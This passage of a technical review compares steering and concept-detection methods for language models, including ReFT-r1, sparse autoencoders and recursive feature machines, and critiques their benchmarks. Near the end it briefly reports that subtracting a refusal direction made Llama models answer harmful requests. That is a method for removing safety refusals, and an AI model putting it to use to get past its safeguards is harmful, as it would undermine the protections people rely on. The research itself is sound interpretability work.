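Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same scoring and published some of the rated answers. They steered the model towards alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir", then added a warning about drinking too much. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they steered the model towards China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended the sights of Beijing. Its ratings were 2, 0 and 1, which have an ordinary average of 1 but a harmonic mean of 0.

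Because the ratings are whole numbers, an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.2 therefore means that at least 80% of the answers were rated 0 on at least one criterion.

### How ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both tasks

Difference of means and linear probes find a direction without accounting for its effect on the model's output. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which does account for that effect. It trains a single vector w both to detect the concept in the model's activations and to add it to them.

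For each training text, the method computes a reading at every token, aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w). It averages the k largest readings to get a number ā, and adds āw to the activation at every token. If the readings at four tokens are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and k = 2, then ā = 2 and all four activations move by 2w. Training adjusts w to minimise

−Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, with āw added) + λ × (sum of the readings outside the top k).

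The first term is small when the added vector makes the model likely to write each token of the training answer, so it favours vectors that steer. The second term penalises readings on the other tokens, and in the example it equals 0.5λ. The two tasks are linked because the amount added depends on the readings. If no token in a text extends along w, ā is zero and the method adds nothing. After training, researchers scale w to length one and use it like any other direction.

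The supervised steering vector, one of the baselines, also learns by making the training answers more likely, but it adds the same vector w to every token, regardless of the readings.

### Results

The table gives averages over the four layers and separate steering scores for the larger model. The prompting row uses a language model's rating of each text for detection, and a prompt written by GPT-4o-mini telling Gemma to include the concept for steering. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank edit to the activations instead of the weights.

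| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 9B, layer 20 | Steering, 9B, layer 31 | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
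| SAE, feature with the label | 0.695 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

Difference of means had the best average detection score, although the probe and ReFT-r1 were within 0.004 of it. A classifier that only counts the words in a text reached 0.914, so many of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone.

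In steering, difference of means averaged only 0.239, less than half of ReFT-r1's score. An average that low means that at least three-quarters of its answers scored zero. The probe matched difference of means at detecting concepts but scored less than half as high in steering, which the distinction between filters and patterns would predict.

The supervised steering vector had the lowest steering score even though it was trained to change the model's output, so training through the model doesn't fully explain ReFT-r1's success. Scaling the addition by the readings or penalizing the other readings must also matter, but the table can't separate their effects.

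Prompting had an advantage over directions in this test because Gemma was trained to follow instructions, and because the prompt describes the concept in words, as does the description the judge uses to rate the answer. Still, someone who only wants a model to mention a concept has little reason to use a direction instead of a prompt.

### Were the directions, the labels or the selection at fault?

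Taking the concepts from SAE labels guarantees that each concept has a corresponding feature, but this helps SAEs only if the label is right. Suppose a feature responds to legal citations but is labelled "references to courts". The other methods learn from 144 new examples about courts, while the SAE has to use the direction for citations. The benchmark then counts the labelling error as a failure of the direction.

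Wu and colleagues partly tested this by ignoring the labels and choosing, for each concept, the feature with the highest AUROC on the training texts. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs usually contained a feature that detected the concept well, and most of the original deficit came from using the wrong one. The selected features still scored 0.025 below difference of means and were about as accurate as counting words.

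The same change did not improve steering, where the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. This may be because SAE decoder directions steer badly, or because choosing features by what activates them is a poor way to find the ones that steer well.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue for the second explanation. They start with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens it favours, and keep the top 20. They then compute two scores for each feature:

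- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that also appear among those 20.
- The output score measures whether the feature promotes those tokens. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction and multiply its probability by (1 − rank/vocabulary size). The score is the increase in this product over the unsteered model.

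One feature at layer 8 is active on words like "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its 20 tokens are forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

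Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Among 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both.

Arad and colleagues then measured how often steered text contained any of a feature's 20 tokens. Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average from around 0.5–0.6 occurrences per text to about 1. Discarding the same number at random had no significant effect. The test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

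AxBench gives a more independent test, because its judge rates the answer against the feature's written label. The table shows steering scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

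With the strictest filter, SAEs scored higher than ReFT-r1 (0.401) at layer 31 and came within 10% of LoRA (0.602) at layer 20. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with Wu's unfiltered ones. Their own unfiltered features did better than Wu's, especially at layer 31, so something else in their procedure also helped. Compared with their own unfiltered features, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

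The SAE's filtered average also excludes concepts whose features fail the filter, while difference of means and ReFT-r1 are still scored on all 500. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can identify them in advance, but not that an SAE can steer a concept chosen by someone else. A fair ranking would require scoring the other methods on only the concepts that passed.

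Other selection methods combine the two kinds of evidence. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral ones, keeps the top 300, and drops those that barely change the model's output probabilities. It also finds that the strength a feature needs depends on its layer. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 needed more than the maximum strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. A range of strengths that suits one layer could therefore make features in a later layer look useless.

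*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) points to feature splitting as another reason that selection fails. If an SAE splits a concept among several features, the feature with the best statistical score captures only part of the concept. Features whose directions were close to a linear probe's steered about as well as the top-scoring ones, so the paper recommends including them.

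### The May 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well as the selection. They claim in their paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", and by adding a good deal of supervision they found features that steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA.

The labels were tags that users had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, including ones on cooking, law and sports. A post was predicted to have a given tag if the fraction of its tokens on which an SAE feature was active exceeded a threshold. Every pairing of a feature with a tag was scored by how well these predictions matched the users' tags, using the best threshold for that pairing.

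Their score was a version of F1 that adjusts for how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, they weighted a false alarm about ten times as heavily as a miss. This favours features active almost only on the tagged posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs in each forum.

They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping the chosen features. For each feature they tried 20 strengths, with 20 answers at each, and used cross-validation so that each chosen strength was scored on answers that hadn't been used to choose it. Each choice used 15 instructions, compared with five in AxBench. They tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a cleaner test.

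On several forums, the average steering score matched AxBench's figure for LoRA, but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is limited because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which measured it at other layers and on other concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on AxBench's, probably because a label like "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical automatic one. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but they did not retrain it.

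However, easier concepts don't explain everything. With the old labels, SAE steering was far behind prompting on the concept rating alone, but with the new labels it came close. If the new concepts had only been easier, both methods should have improved, and the gap between them could have remained.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tested the effect of selection separately from labelling. They restored the original automatic labels of the features their procedure had selected, and compared these features with random ones. The selected features steered better, even without the filter on output scores, so the procedure helped both by finding features that steer well and by naming them more accurately. Dropping the output-score filter lowered performance only modestly. This is surprising given Arad's results, and it suggests that a feature that matches a human topic very cleanly often affects the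 output too.

As with Arad's filter, selection limits what the experiment can show. Each SAE has about 131,000 features, and the experiment kept at most 50 pairs per forum. It shows that the dictionary contains good steering directions for topics common enough to have many posts. The same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

The rebuttal also raises doubts about the judge. When a feature labelled "training" filled an answer with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, the judge gave it 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 when a feature labelled "cavalry" introduced a horse. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but there was no clear bias towards one steering method. Such errors would lower every method's score, but they would change the ranking only if they affected some methods more than others.

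Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend SAEs for controlling models in practice. They describe steering with a feature as "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful for checking whether a label describes what the feature does.

### Designing a vector from many features

AxBench steers with one feature at a time. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) combines up to 100 features in a method called DESSIRT. DESSIRT chooses features based on how often each is active on texts with the desired property and on other texts.

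If a feature is active with probability p on one set and q on the other, its state carries this much information about which set a text came from:

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A feature that is active 20% of the time on one set and never on the other carries 0.108 bits. For a feature active 60% and 40% of the time, the figure is 0.029 bits. Both differ by 20 percentage points, but the rarer feature is almost four times as informative.

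Because feature directions overlap, adding one feature's decoder direction also changes the activations of others. Selecting features only by how informative they are would ignore this, so DESSIRT uses the SAE's weights to estimate how a steering vector v would change every feature's activation rate. To a first approximation, the change for feature i is proportional to p(1 − p)(eᵢ·v), where eᵢ is the encoder direction. The procedure adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that should bring the overall pattern of activity closest to the target and readjusting the earlier ones. It rejects any candidate that would move the pattern too far from that of ordinary text.

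Morise tested DESSIRT by asking models for a question about a debate topic and steering them towards one of seven types, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. A judge model then classified each question. With Gemma-2-9B steered at layer 31, DESSIRT produced the intended type 95% of the time on average across the seven types, compared with 88% for an earlier SAE method and 82% for prompting. DESSIRT beat prompting on five of the seven types, but most of its average lead over prompting came from questions about scope, where prompting succeeded only 26% of the time.

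These figures are for the best of up to 34 combinations of strength and budget, chosen using the same 200 topics on which the figures were measured, whereas prompting has no strength to tune. The vectors also required 10,000 to 16,000 example texts per type, about a hundred times as many as AxBench used per concept. The experiment did not include difference of means, an obvious competitor with that much labelled data. The results therefore show an improvement over another way of combining SAE features, but not that the SAE was needed.

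A second experiment, on making models safer, suggests that a feature's effect matters more than its label. Of the ten features with the most influence on the vector, only four were active on passages clearly related to harm or refusal. The other six were active on conversational phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

### Sparse probing

For detection, researchers can avoid the problem of labels by training a classifier on SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. The researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, took the activation at the last token, and computed its SAE features. They then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the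 two classes.

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. But they could still help a classifier learn. If a concept corresponds to a few features, a classifier that uses only those has less noise to fit, which should matter most when data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni's team therefore varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels.

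They mainly measured whether SAEs are worth adding to the methods a practitioner already has. Those methods were represented by five classifiers trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then repeated this with SAE classifiers added to the set.

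With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, evidently by luck in some cases, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE classifiers scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks, but average performance again did not improve. Validation scores are unreliable with mislabelled data, so the team compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and the SAE classifier did no better.

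SAE classifiers were also less robust when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, partly because they used irrelevant features. A classifier for the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which responded to equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms raised its AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024. Labels help here because a person can see which features don't belong. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could match most such benefits, including finding mislabelled examples and spurious correlations in the data.

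These experiments used labelled data to choose the SAE features, and the classifier could use many of them at once, so neither bad feature labels nor the limit of one feature per concept can explain why SAEs failed to help. AxBench's conclusion therefore holds up better for detection than for steering. SAEs offer no advantage in detection when labelled examples are already available.

### Images

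Steering is hard to measure in language models because a researcher has to choose a token and a layer and then rely on a judge. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by using vision models that turn an image into a single vector. It steers by removing a concept, which means deleting the part of the vector along the concept's direction, and then passes the result to a small classifier.

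They measure two effects of the deletion. Collateral damage is how much accuracy the classifier loses on images that never had the concept, so 0 is ideal. Steering disparity applies when they have added the concept artificially, such as a "husky" watermark on pictures of cats. It is the share of the resulting accuracy loss that remains after the deletion, so 0 means full recovery and 1 means no recovery.

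The table shows detection and collateral damage for the model DINOv2 on photographs of faces and of skin lesions. It also shows steering disparity for another model, SigLIP, on two watermarks. A linear SVM is a linear classifier trained to maximize the gap between the classes. The filtered SAE method uses one classifier to select 16 features and another to weight them.

| Method | Faces: AUROC | Faces: damage (points) | Lesions: AUROC | Lesions: damage (points) | Watermark 1: loss remaining | Watermark 2: loss remaining |
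|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on SAE features | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 2.86 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Filtered SAE features | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.86 | 9.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Difference of means on SAE features | 0.83 | 16.2 | 0.83 | 9.52 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

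Part of AxBench's ranking also holds here. Computing the difference of means on SAE features instead of raw activations never improved any of these figures, and it made watermark removal clearly worse. Difference of means led on detection in AxBench, but here the trained classifiers did better. Difference of means removed watermarks better than any other method in the table, but it did far more collateral damage than the trained classifiers.

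The damage on faces probably comes from correlated concepts. The classifier had to tell men from women, and many of the 39 concepts, such as baldness, are much more common in one sex. The average difference between bald and other people therefore includes a difference between men and women, and deleting it removes information the classifier needs. This problem doesn't arise with the watermarks because the researchers compared each image with a copy of itself.

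Low collateral damage doesn't prove that a method removes the right thing, since deleting an irrelevant direction would also do no harm. The SVM did almost no damage on faces but left 39% and 69% of the loss in place on the watermarks. Another SAE method did the least damage on faces, at 0.01 points, but its direction for each concept was almost identical to its direction for some other concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues didn't measure whether removal succeeded for faces or lesions, so those results can't show which method removes a concept best. No method did well on two kinds of image corruption, blur and noise, where at least 81% of the loss remained.

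### Recursive feature machines and SAEs

AxBench, SwordBench and the sparse-probing study do not include recursive feature machines (RFMs), and the RFM experiments by Beaglehole and colleagues on hallucination and code translation did not include SAEs. Difference of means steered worse than RFMs in one group and better than SAEs in the other, but this is not enough to rank RFMs above SAEs, because the order of the baselines changes between the groups. Linear probes steered better than difference of means on code translation and much worse in AxBench. Ranking RFMs and SAEs requires testing both on the same models and concepts, with steering strengths tuned in the same way.

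SwordBench offers some evidence on detection because it includes two non-linear classifiers, one of which is a kernel method like an RFM but doesn't reshape distances. Both matched the linear SVM, scoring 0.88 on faces and 0.91 on lesions, so a non-linear predictor offered little benefit on those concepts.

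## Five extraction methods tested on 512 concepts

The RFM steering results described earlier covered a few concepts, such as JavaScript and Cam Newton. Beaglehole and colleagues later built a benchmark of 512 concepts, which Davarmanesh and colleagues used to compare RFM, linear regression, logistic regression, difference of means and PCA on Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test sparse autoencoders. Radhakrishnan, one of Davarmanesh's coauthors, also co-developed RFMs. The choice of token from which activations were taken affected the scores far more than the choice between RFM and difference of means.

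### Concepts, prompts and scores

The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each. MIT News gives examples: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), experts (medievalist, social influencer), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), personas (Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson) and places someone might love (Boston, Kuala Lumpur). The benchmark's term for people who love a place is "topophiles".

Each training prompt asks for the model's thoughts on one of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with a prefix that brings out the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The other half use different statements and have no prefix. Each method searches for one direction per layer that separates the two halves, and steering adds these directions at every layer except the first.

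The steered model then answers five questions, which are the same for every concept in a class. One question for fears is "What is the scariest thing in the world?" GPT-4o gives each answer a 1 if it expresses the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. The model answers each question at several steering strengths (six in the main comparison), and only the best answer counts. A concept's score is its average over the five questions, a class's score is the average over its concepts, and the overall score is the average over the five classes.

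Davarmanesh and colleagues describe these scores as the percentage of concepts steered, but 78% means that at least one strength worked on about 78% of the questions. That score could come from every concept succeeding on about four questions out of five, or from most concepts succeeding on all five and the rest on none.

### Which token to read

Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which announce the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Each of them can take in information from the whole prompt, so any of them could carry the concept. Beaglehole's team had always read the closing marker. The table shows the overall scores, in per cent, for each token and for a rule that chooses a token at each layer:

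| Method | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 |
| Difference of means | 49.4 | 24.3 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 74.4 |
| PCA | 49.1 | 24.2 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression | 55.1 | 26.8 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 69.7 |
| Linear regression | 34.2 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 34.6 | 50.8 |

With the closing marker as the token, RFM leads difference of means by 7.2 points. Choosing the token by attention instead raises RFM by 28.9 points and difference of means by 32.3, which narrows the gap to 3.8. Difference of means with the token chosen by attention beats RFM with the closing marker by 25 points.

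The classes differ even more:

| Class | RFM, opening marker | RFM, closing marker | RFM, by attention | Difference of means, opening marker | Difference of means, closing marker | Difference of means, by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 5.9 | 75.6 |
| Topophiles | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 15.4 | 77.3 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 39.0 | 48.9 | 60.2 |
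| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 | 9.2 | 43.1 | 61.0 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 53.9 | 97.1 | 97.8 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, extracting directions at the closing marker gives no usable direction for most fears. Two tokens earlier, the same method and prompts give directions that work on three-quarters of the questions. Moods show the opposite pattern, so no single token suits every concept. A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for a concept.

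The experts class accounts for nearly all of RFM's remaining lead over difference of means. In that class, RFM is 17.6 points ahead when attention chooses the token. Across the other four classes, RFM averages 78.1% and difference of means averages 77.7%.

PCA and difference of means score almost the same throughout. Davarmanesh applies PCA to the paired differences without subtracting their mean, so the two methods should find similar directions when the prefix shifts the activations by much more than they otherwise vary. The prefix is a whole sentence telling the model to play a role, which probably causes a shift that large.

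The ranking of the other methods depends on which token is used. Logistic regression beats difference of means with all four fixed tokens but loses to it when the token is selected by attention. The two kinds of method also ranked in opposite orders in the code-translation experiment and AxBench. Those experiments differed in many other ways, but the choice of token alone can reverse such a ranking.

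### Choosing the token by attention

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there are 4³² ways to assign one of the four tokens to each layer, about 18 billion billion. Nobody can test them all. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead use the model's attention weights, the proportions in which a token draws on itself and the tokens before it at each layer. Their rule assumes that a token that attends strongly to the prefix has taken in the concept:

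1. Run the model on the prompts that have the prefix.
2. At each layer, add up the attention that each of the four final tokens pays to all the tokens of the prefix.
3. Record each token's highest total across the prompts.
4. At that layer, read the activations of the token with the highest record.

Suppose the opening marker's attention to the prefix is 0.30 on one prompt and 0.06 on another, and the closing marker's is 0.20 and 0.18. The rule chooses the opening marker because 0.30 is the highest single value. Averaging over the prompts would choose the closing marker, because its mean is 0.19 and the opening marker's is 0.18.

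Using averages instead of maxima lowers RFM from 78.2% to 73.1% and difference of means from 74.4% to 66.3%. On topophiles, difference of means drops from 77.3% to 42.9%. Even if attention tracks the concept, that is no obvious reason to prefer the maximum, which lets one unusual prompt determine the token for a whole layer.

Still, RFM averages 78.2% with the rule and 73.5% with the best fixed token for each class, even when we choose that token after seeing the scores. The difference comes mainly from the experts class, where the rule scores 78.6% and the best fixed token 54.7%. This suggests that for some concepts, different layers need different tokens.

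Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix. This helped less, perhaps because a prefix shifts the position of every later token, which changes activations for reasons unrelated to the concept.

The rule measures attention to a prefix, so it can't be applied directly to data like AxBench's, where the concept appears somewhere in an ordinary answer.

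### Soft labels

The methods in the comparison use hard labels, giving every prompt with a prefix a 1 and every other prompt a 0. But a prefix about being afraid of snakes would greatly change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" and hardly affect the answer to "What color is the sky?". Labeling both prompts 1 teaches the predictor to recognise the prefix, whether or not the concept is active.

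Soft labels replace the 1s with attention:

1. At each layer, choose a token by the rule above.
2. Label each prompt that has the prefix with that token's total attention to the prefix on that prompt.
3. Label every prompt without the prefix 0.
4. Train linear regression or an RFM to predict these numbers from the activations, and extract the direction as usual.

An example shows why this can change the direction. Suppose the prefix moves every activation by 1 along the first axis because the prompt is longer, and by up to 2 along the second axis, depending on how active the concept is. Without the prefix, all activations are at (0, 0). With it, one prompt's activation is at (1, 0), where the concept is inactive, and another's is at (1, 2), where the concept is strong.

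With hard labels, linear regression can fit the data perfectly using the direction (1, 0), which represents the prefix rather than the concept. If the soft labels for the two prompts are 0 and 0.4, the perfect fit lies along (0, 1), the concept's direction. Difference of means points along (1, 1), a mixture of the two.

On Llama-3.1-8B, soft labels raised RFM from 78.2% to 94.8% and linear regression from 50.8% to 83.5%. Linear regression, which had the lowest score with hard labels, gained the most, as the example would suggest. With soft labels, it also beat RFM with hard labels. RFM still led by 11.3 points when both used soft labels, which is good evidence that it can find better steering directions than linear regression from the same prompts and labels. Logistic regression scored much higher than linear regression with hard labels and could also use soft labels, but the published comparison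 doesn't include that combination.

In their standard form, difference of means and PCA can't use soft labels, because they only use which group each prompt belongs to. Difference of means could easily be adapted by weighting each activation by its attention to the prefix, but Davarmanesh and colleagues did not test this version. The gap between 94.8% for RFM and 74.4% for difference of means therefore reflects both the labels and the method.

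The soft-label runs also had ten steering strengths to choose from, while the hard-label runs had six. When the researchers gave the hard-label runs all ten, the overall score stayed at about 78%, so the extra strengths don't explain the improvement.

The same check shows roughly how noisy the scores are. The longer list contains all six original strengths, so the best answer should never get worse. Yet the score fell from 78% to 73% for topophiles and from 79% to 77% for experts. Something else must have varied between the runs, such as the sampled answers or the judge's decisions. Differences of a few points within one class are unreliable, but RFM's 17.6-point lead on experts is too large to dismiss as noise.

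### Models with 70 billion parameters

Soft labels did not help every model at first. The table gives overall RFM scores for two Llama models, with the usual 400 prompts and with three times as many:

| Model | Hard labels, 400 prompts | Soft labels, 400 prompts | Hard labels, 1,200 prompts | Soft labels, 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.0 | 72.5 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 85.9 |

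On Llama-3.1-70B, soft labels lowered the score by 10.5 points. Every class got worse, with experts falling the most, from 87.5% to 70.0%. With 1,200 prompts, soft labels scored slightly higher than hard labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues say that tripling the data hurts hard labels and helps soft ones, which fits their view that hard labels misdescribe the data. But the extra data hurt hard labels only on Llama-3.3-70B, and their score on Llama-3.1-70B barely changed. Davarmanesh and colleagues also normalised the activations and rescaled the soft labels for this experiment, so the extra prompts may not explain all of the improvement in soft labels.

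The comparison is further complicated by differences in steering strength. On Llama-3.3-70B, hard labels were tested at six strengths between 0.40 and 0.45, and soft labels at eight between 0.44 and 0.58, so stronger steering could explain some of the advantage of soft labels there. When asked about their work, models steered with hard labels often gave bland answers, such as "I help plants grow" for the geneticist Gregor Mendel. The direction could have been wrong, or the steering too weak. On Llama-3.1-70B, soft labels finished less than one point ahead, with ten attempts per question to hard labels' six.

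These scores don't match UC San Diego's report that newer and larger models are more steerable. With soft labels, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than both larger ones, and with hard labels, Llama-3.3-70B did worse than the older Llama-3.1-70B.

### Which layers carry the concept

Davarmanesh and colleagues also used attention to find the layers where a concept is most active. At each layer, they tested whether the chosen token attends to the prefix more than expected by chance. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. For each head and prompt, they shuffled the token's attention weights among the earlier tokens 500 times, and counted the real attention to the prefix as significant if at most 1% of the shuffles matched or exceeded it. They excluded the first token, which receives a lot of attention whatever it contains. A layer's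 concept enrichment score is the average number of significant results across heads and prompts.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores are generally highest in layers 5 to 20 and close to zero in the first few and last few layers. In the larger models, the concepts are concentrated in a smaller share of the layers, towards the early layers in Llama-3.3-70B and towards the later layers in two Qwen models. Scores for personas and topophiles peak twice in Llama-3.3-70B, in layers 10 to 40 and in layers 65 to 75.

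To test whether these scores matter for steering, the researchers took five concepts from each class and steered only the layers with the highest scores, or only those with the lowest. Steering the high-scoring layers worked much better. However, steering every layer worked best on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering half of them worked about as well. The scores are more useful for locating a concept than for improving steering.

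### Keeping the best of several strengths

For each question, the benchmark keeps the best answer from any strength. Suppose a direction works on the first two of five questions at a strength of 0.6, on the second, third and fourth at 0.7, and only on the fifth at 0.8. It scores 100%, but a user has to set the strength before seeing the answer, and any one strength would work on at most 60% of the questions. Taking the best answer also gives the judge several chances to accept a bad answer by mistake.

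The low scores suggest that the judge's mistakes are not the main problem. With the closing marker, PCA scored 4.6% on fears despite six attempts at each question, so luck or a lenient judge could not easily produce scores above 70%. The lowest scores for topophiles, experts and personas are also below 13%. For moods, the lowest score is 49.6%, so more of those answers might have passed without steering. Scores for the unsteered model and for random directions would settle this, but the comparison includes neither.

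Davarmanesh and colleagues do not report scores at each strength, so we don't know how much the scores overstate performance for a user with a fixed strength. The overstatement may also differ between methods, because a direction that works only in a narrow range, and at a different strength for each question, can score as high as one that works across the whole range. All the hard-label runs on a model used strengths from Beaglehole's earlier work, so a method that needed a strength outside that list would have looked worse than it was.

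Other evaluations, including Jørgensen and Hansen's, avoid the problem by fixing the strength before testing. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, tunes each vector on half of its questions, then keeps the strength fixed on test questions, 85–88% of which were not used for tuning. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) sets one strength for each combination of model and method. For its PCA directions, the strength is 20 on most models but 2 on Gemma-7B.

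The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the answers make sense. Davarmanesh and colleagues generally set the highest strength to a level where the model's answers became incomplete or incoherent, which is reasonable for finding the limit. But the judge scores only the concept, and a broken answer doesn't lower the score if another strength succeeds. The published questions ask for answers of 20 words or fewer, which gives the model little time to start repeating itself.

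Some of the sample answers for soft labels use the right vocabulary but don't make sense. Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards a theoretical computer scientist, gave "What's the NP-completeness of the halting problem?" as the question that got it hooked. The halting problem can't be NP-complete, because no algorithm can solve it. Llama-3.1-8B, steered towards love of the city of Columbus, answered that it wanted to discover "Columbus' hidden routes", apparently confusing the city with the explorer. A yes-or-no score for the concept can't distinguish these answers from good ones.

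*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends choosing the steering strength in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest strength at which the model still works properly, before it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens or ignores the prompt. From the strengths up to that maximum, the researcher then chooses the one that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of text quality below a set limit.

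A better judging scheme would help too. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the judge classifies answers as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted, and it agreed with a human annotator on 94% of them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives the judge three unlabeled answers in shuffled order: one unsteered, one steered, and one steered along a random direction of the same length. The judge rates each answer for the concept and for how well it carries out the original task.

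The 512-concept scores also don't measure side effects. Every question invites the concept, so a direction that made the model talk about snakes in every answer would score well on the fear of snakes. AxBench's unrelated instructions would catch this, which may be one reason its steering scores look so much lower. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that some combinations of method, model and target behaviour severely disrupted other behaviours. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) applies a broader set of measures to AxBench's 500 concepts and tests a range of strengths for each method with adjustable strength. Testing the 512 concepts the same way would show how much of RFM's 94.8% remains when the rest of the answer must also be good.

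The tests also lack a comparison with prompting. The directions come from prompts that already tell the model, for example, to act as someone afraid of marriage, so the obvious alternative is to leave that instruction in the prompt. Davarmanesh and colleagues argue that steering can do things prompting can't easily do, and give examples in which subtracting a refusal direction made Llama models answer harmful requests. These examples support their argument in the case of refusal, but they don't show that any of the 512 concepts needs a direction rather than a prompt.

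## Whether directions that steer a model also detect the concept

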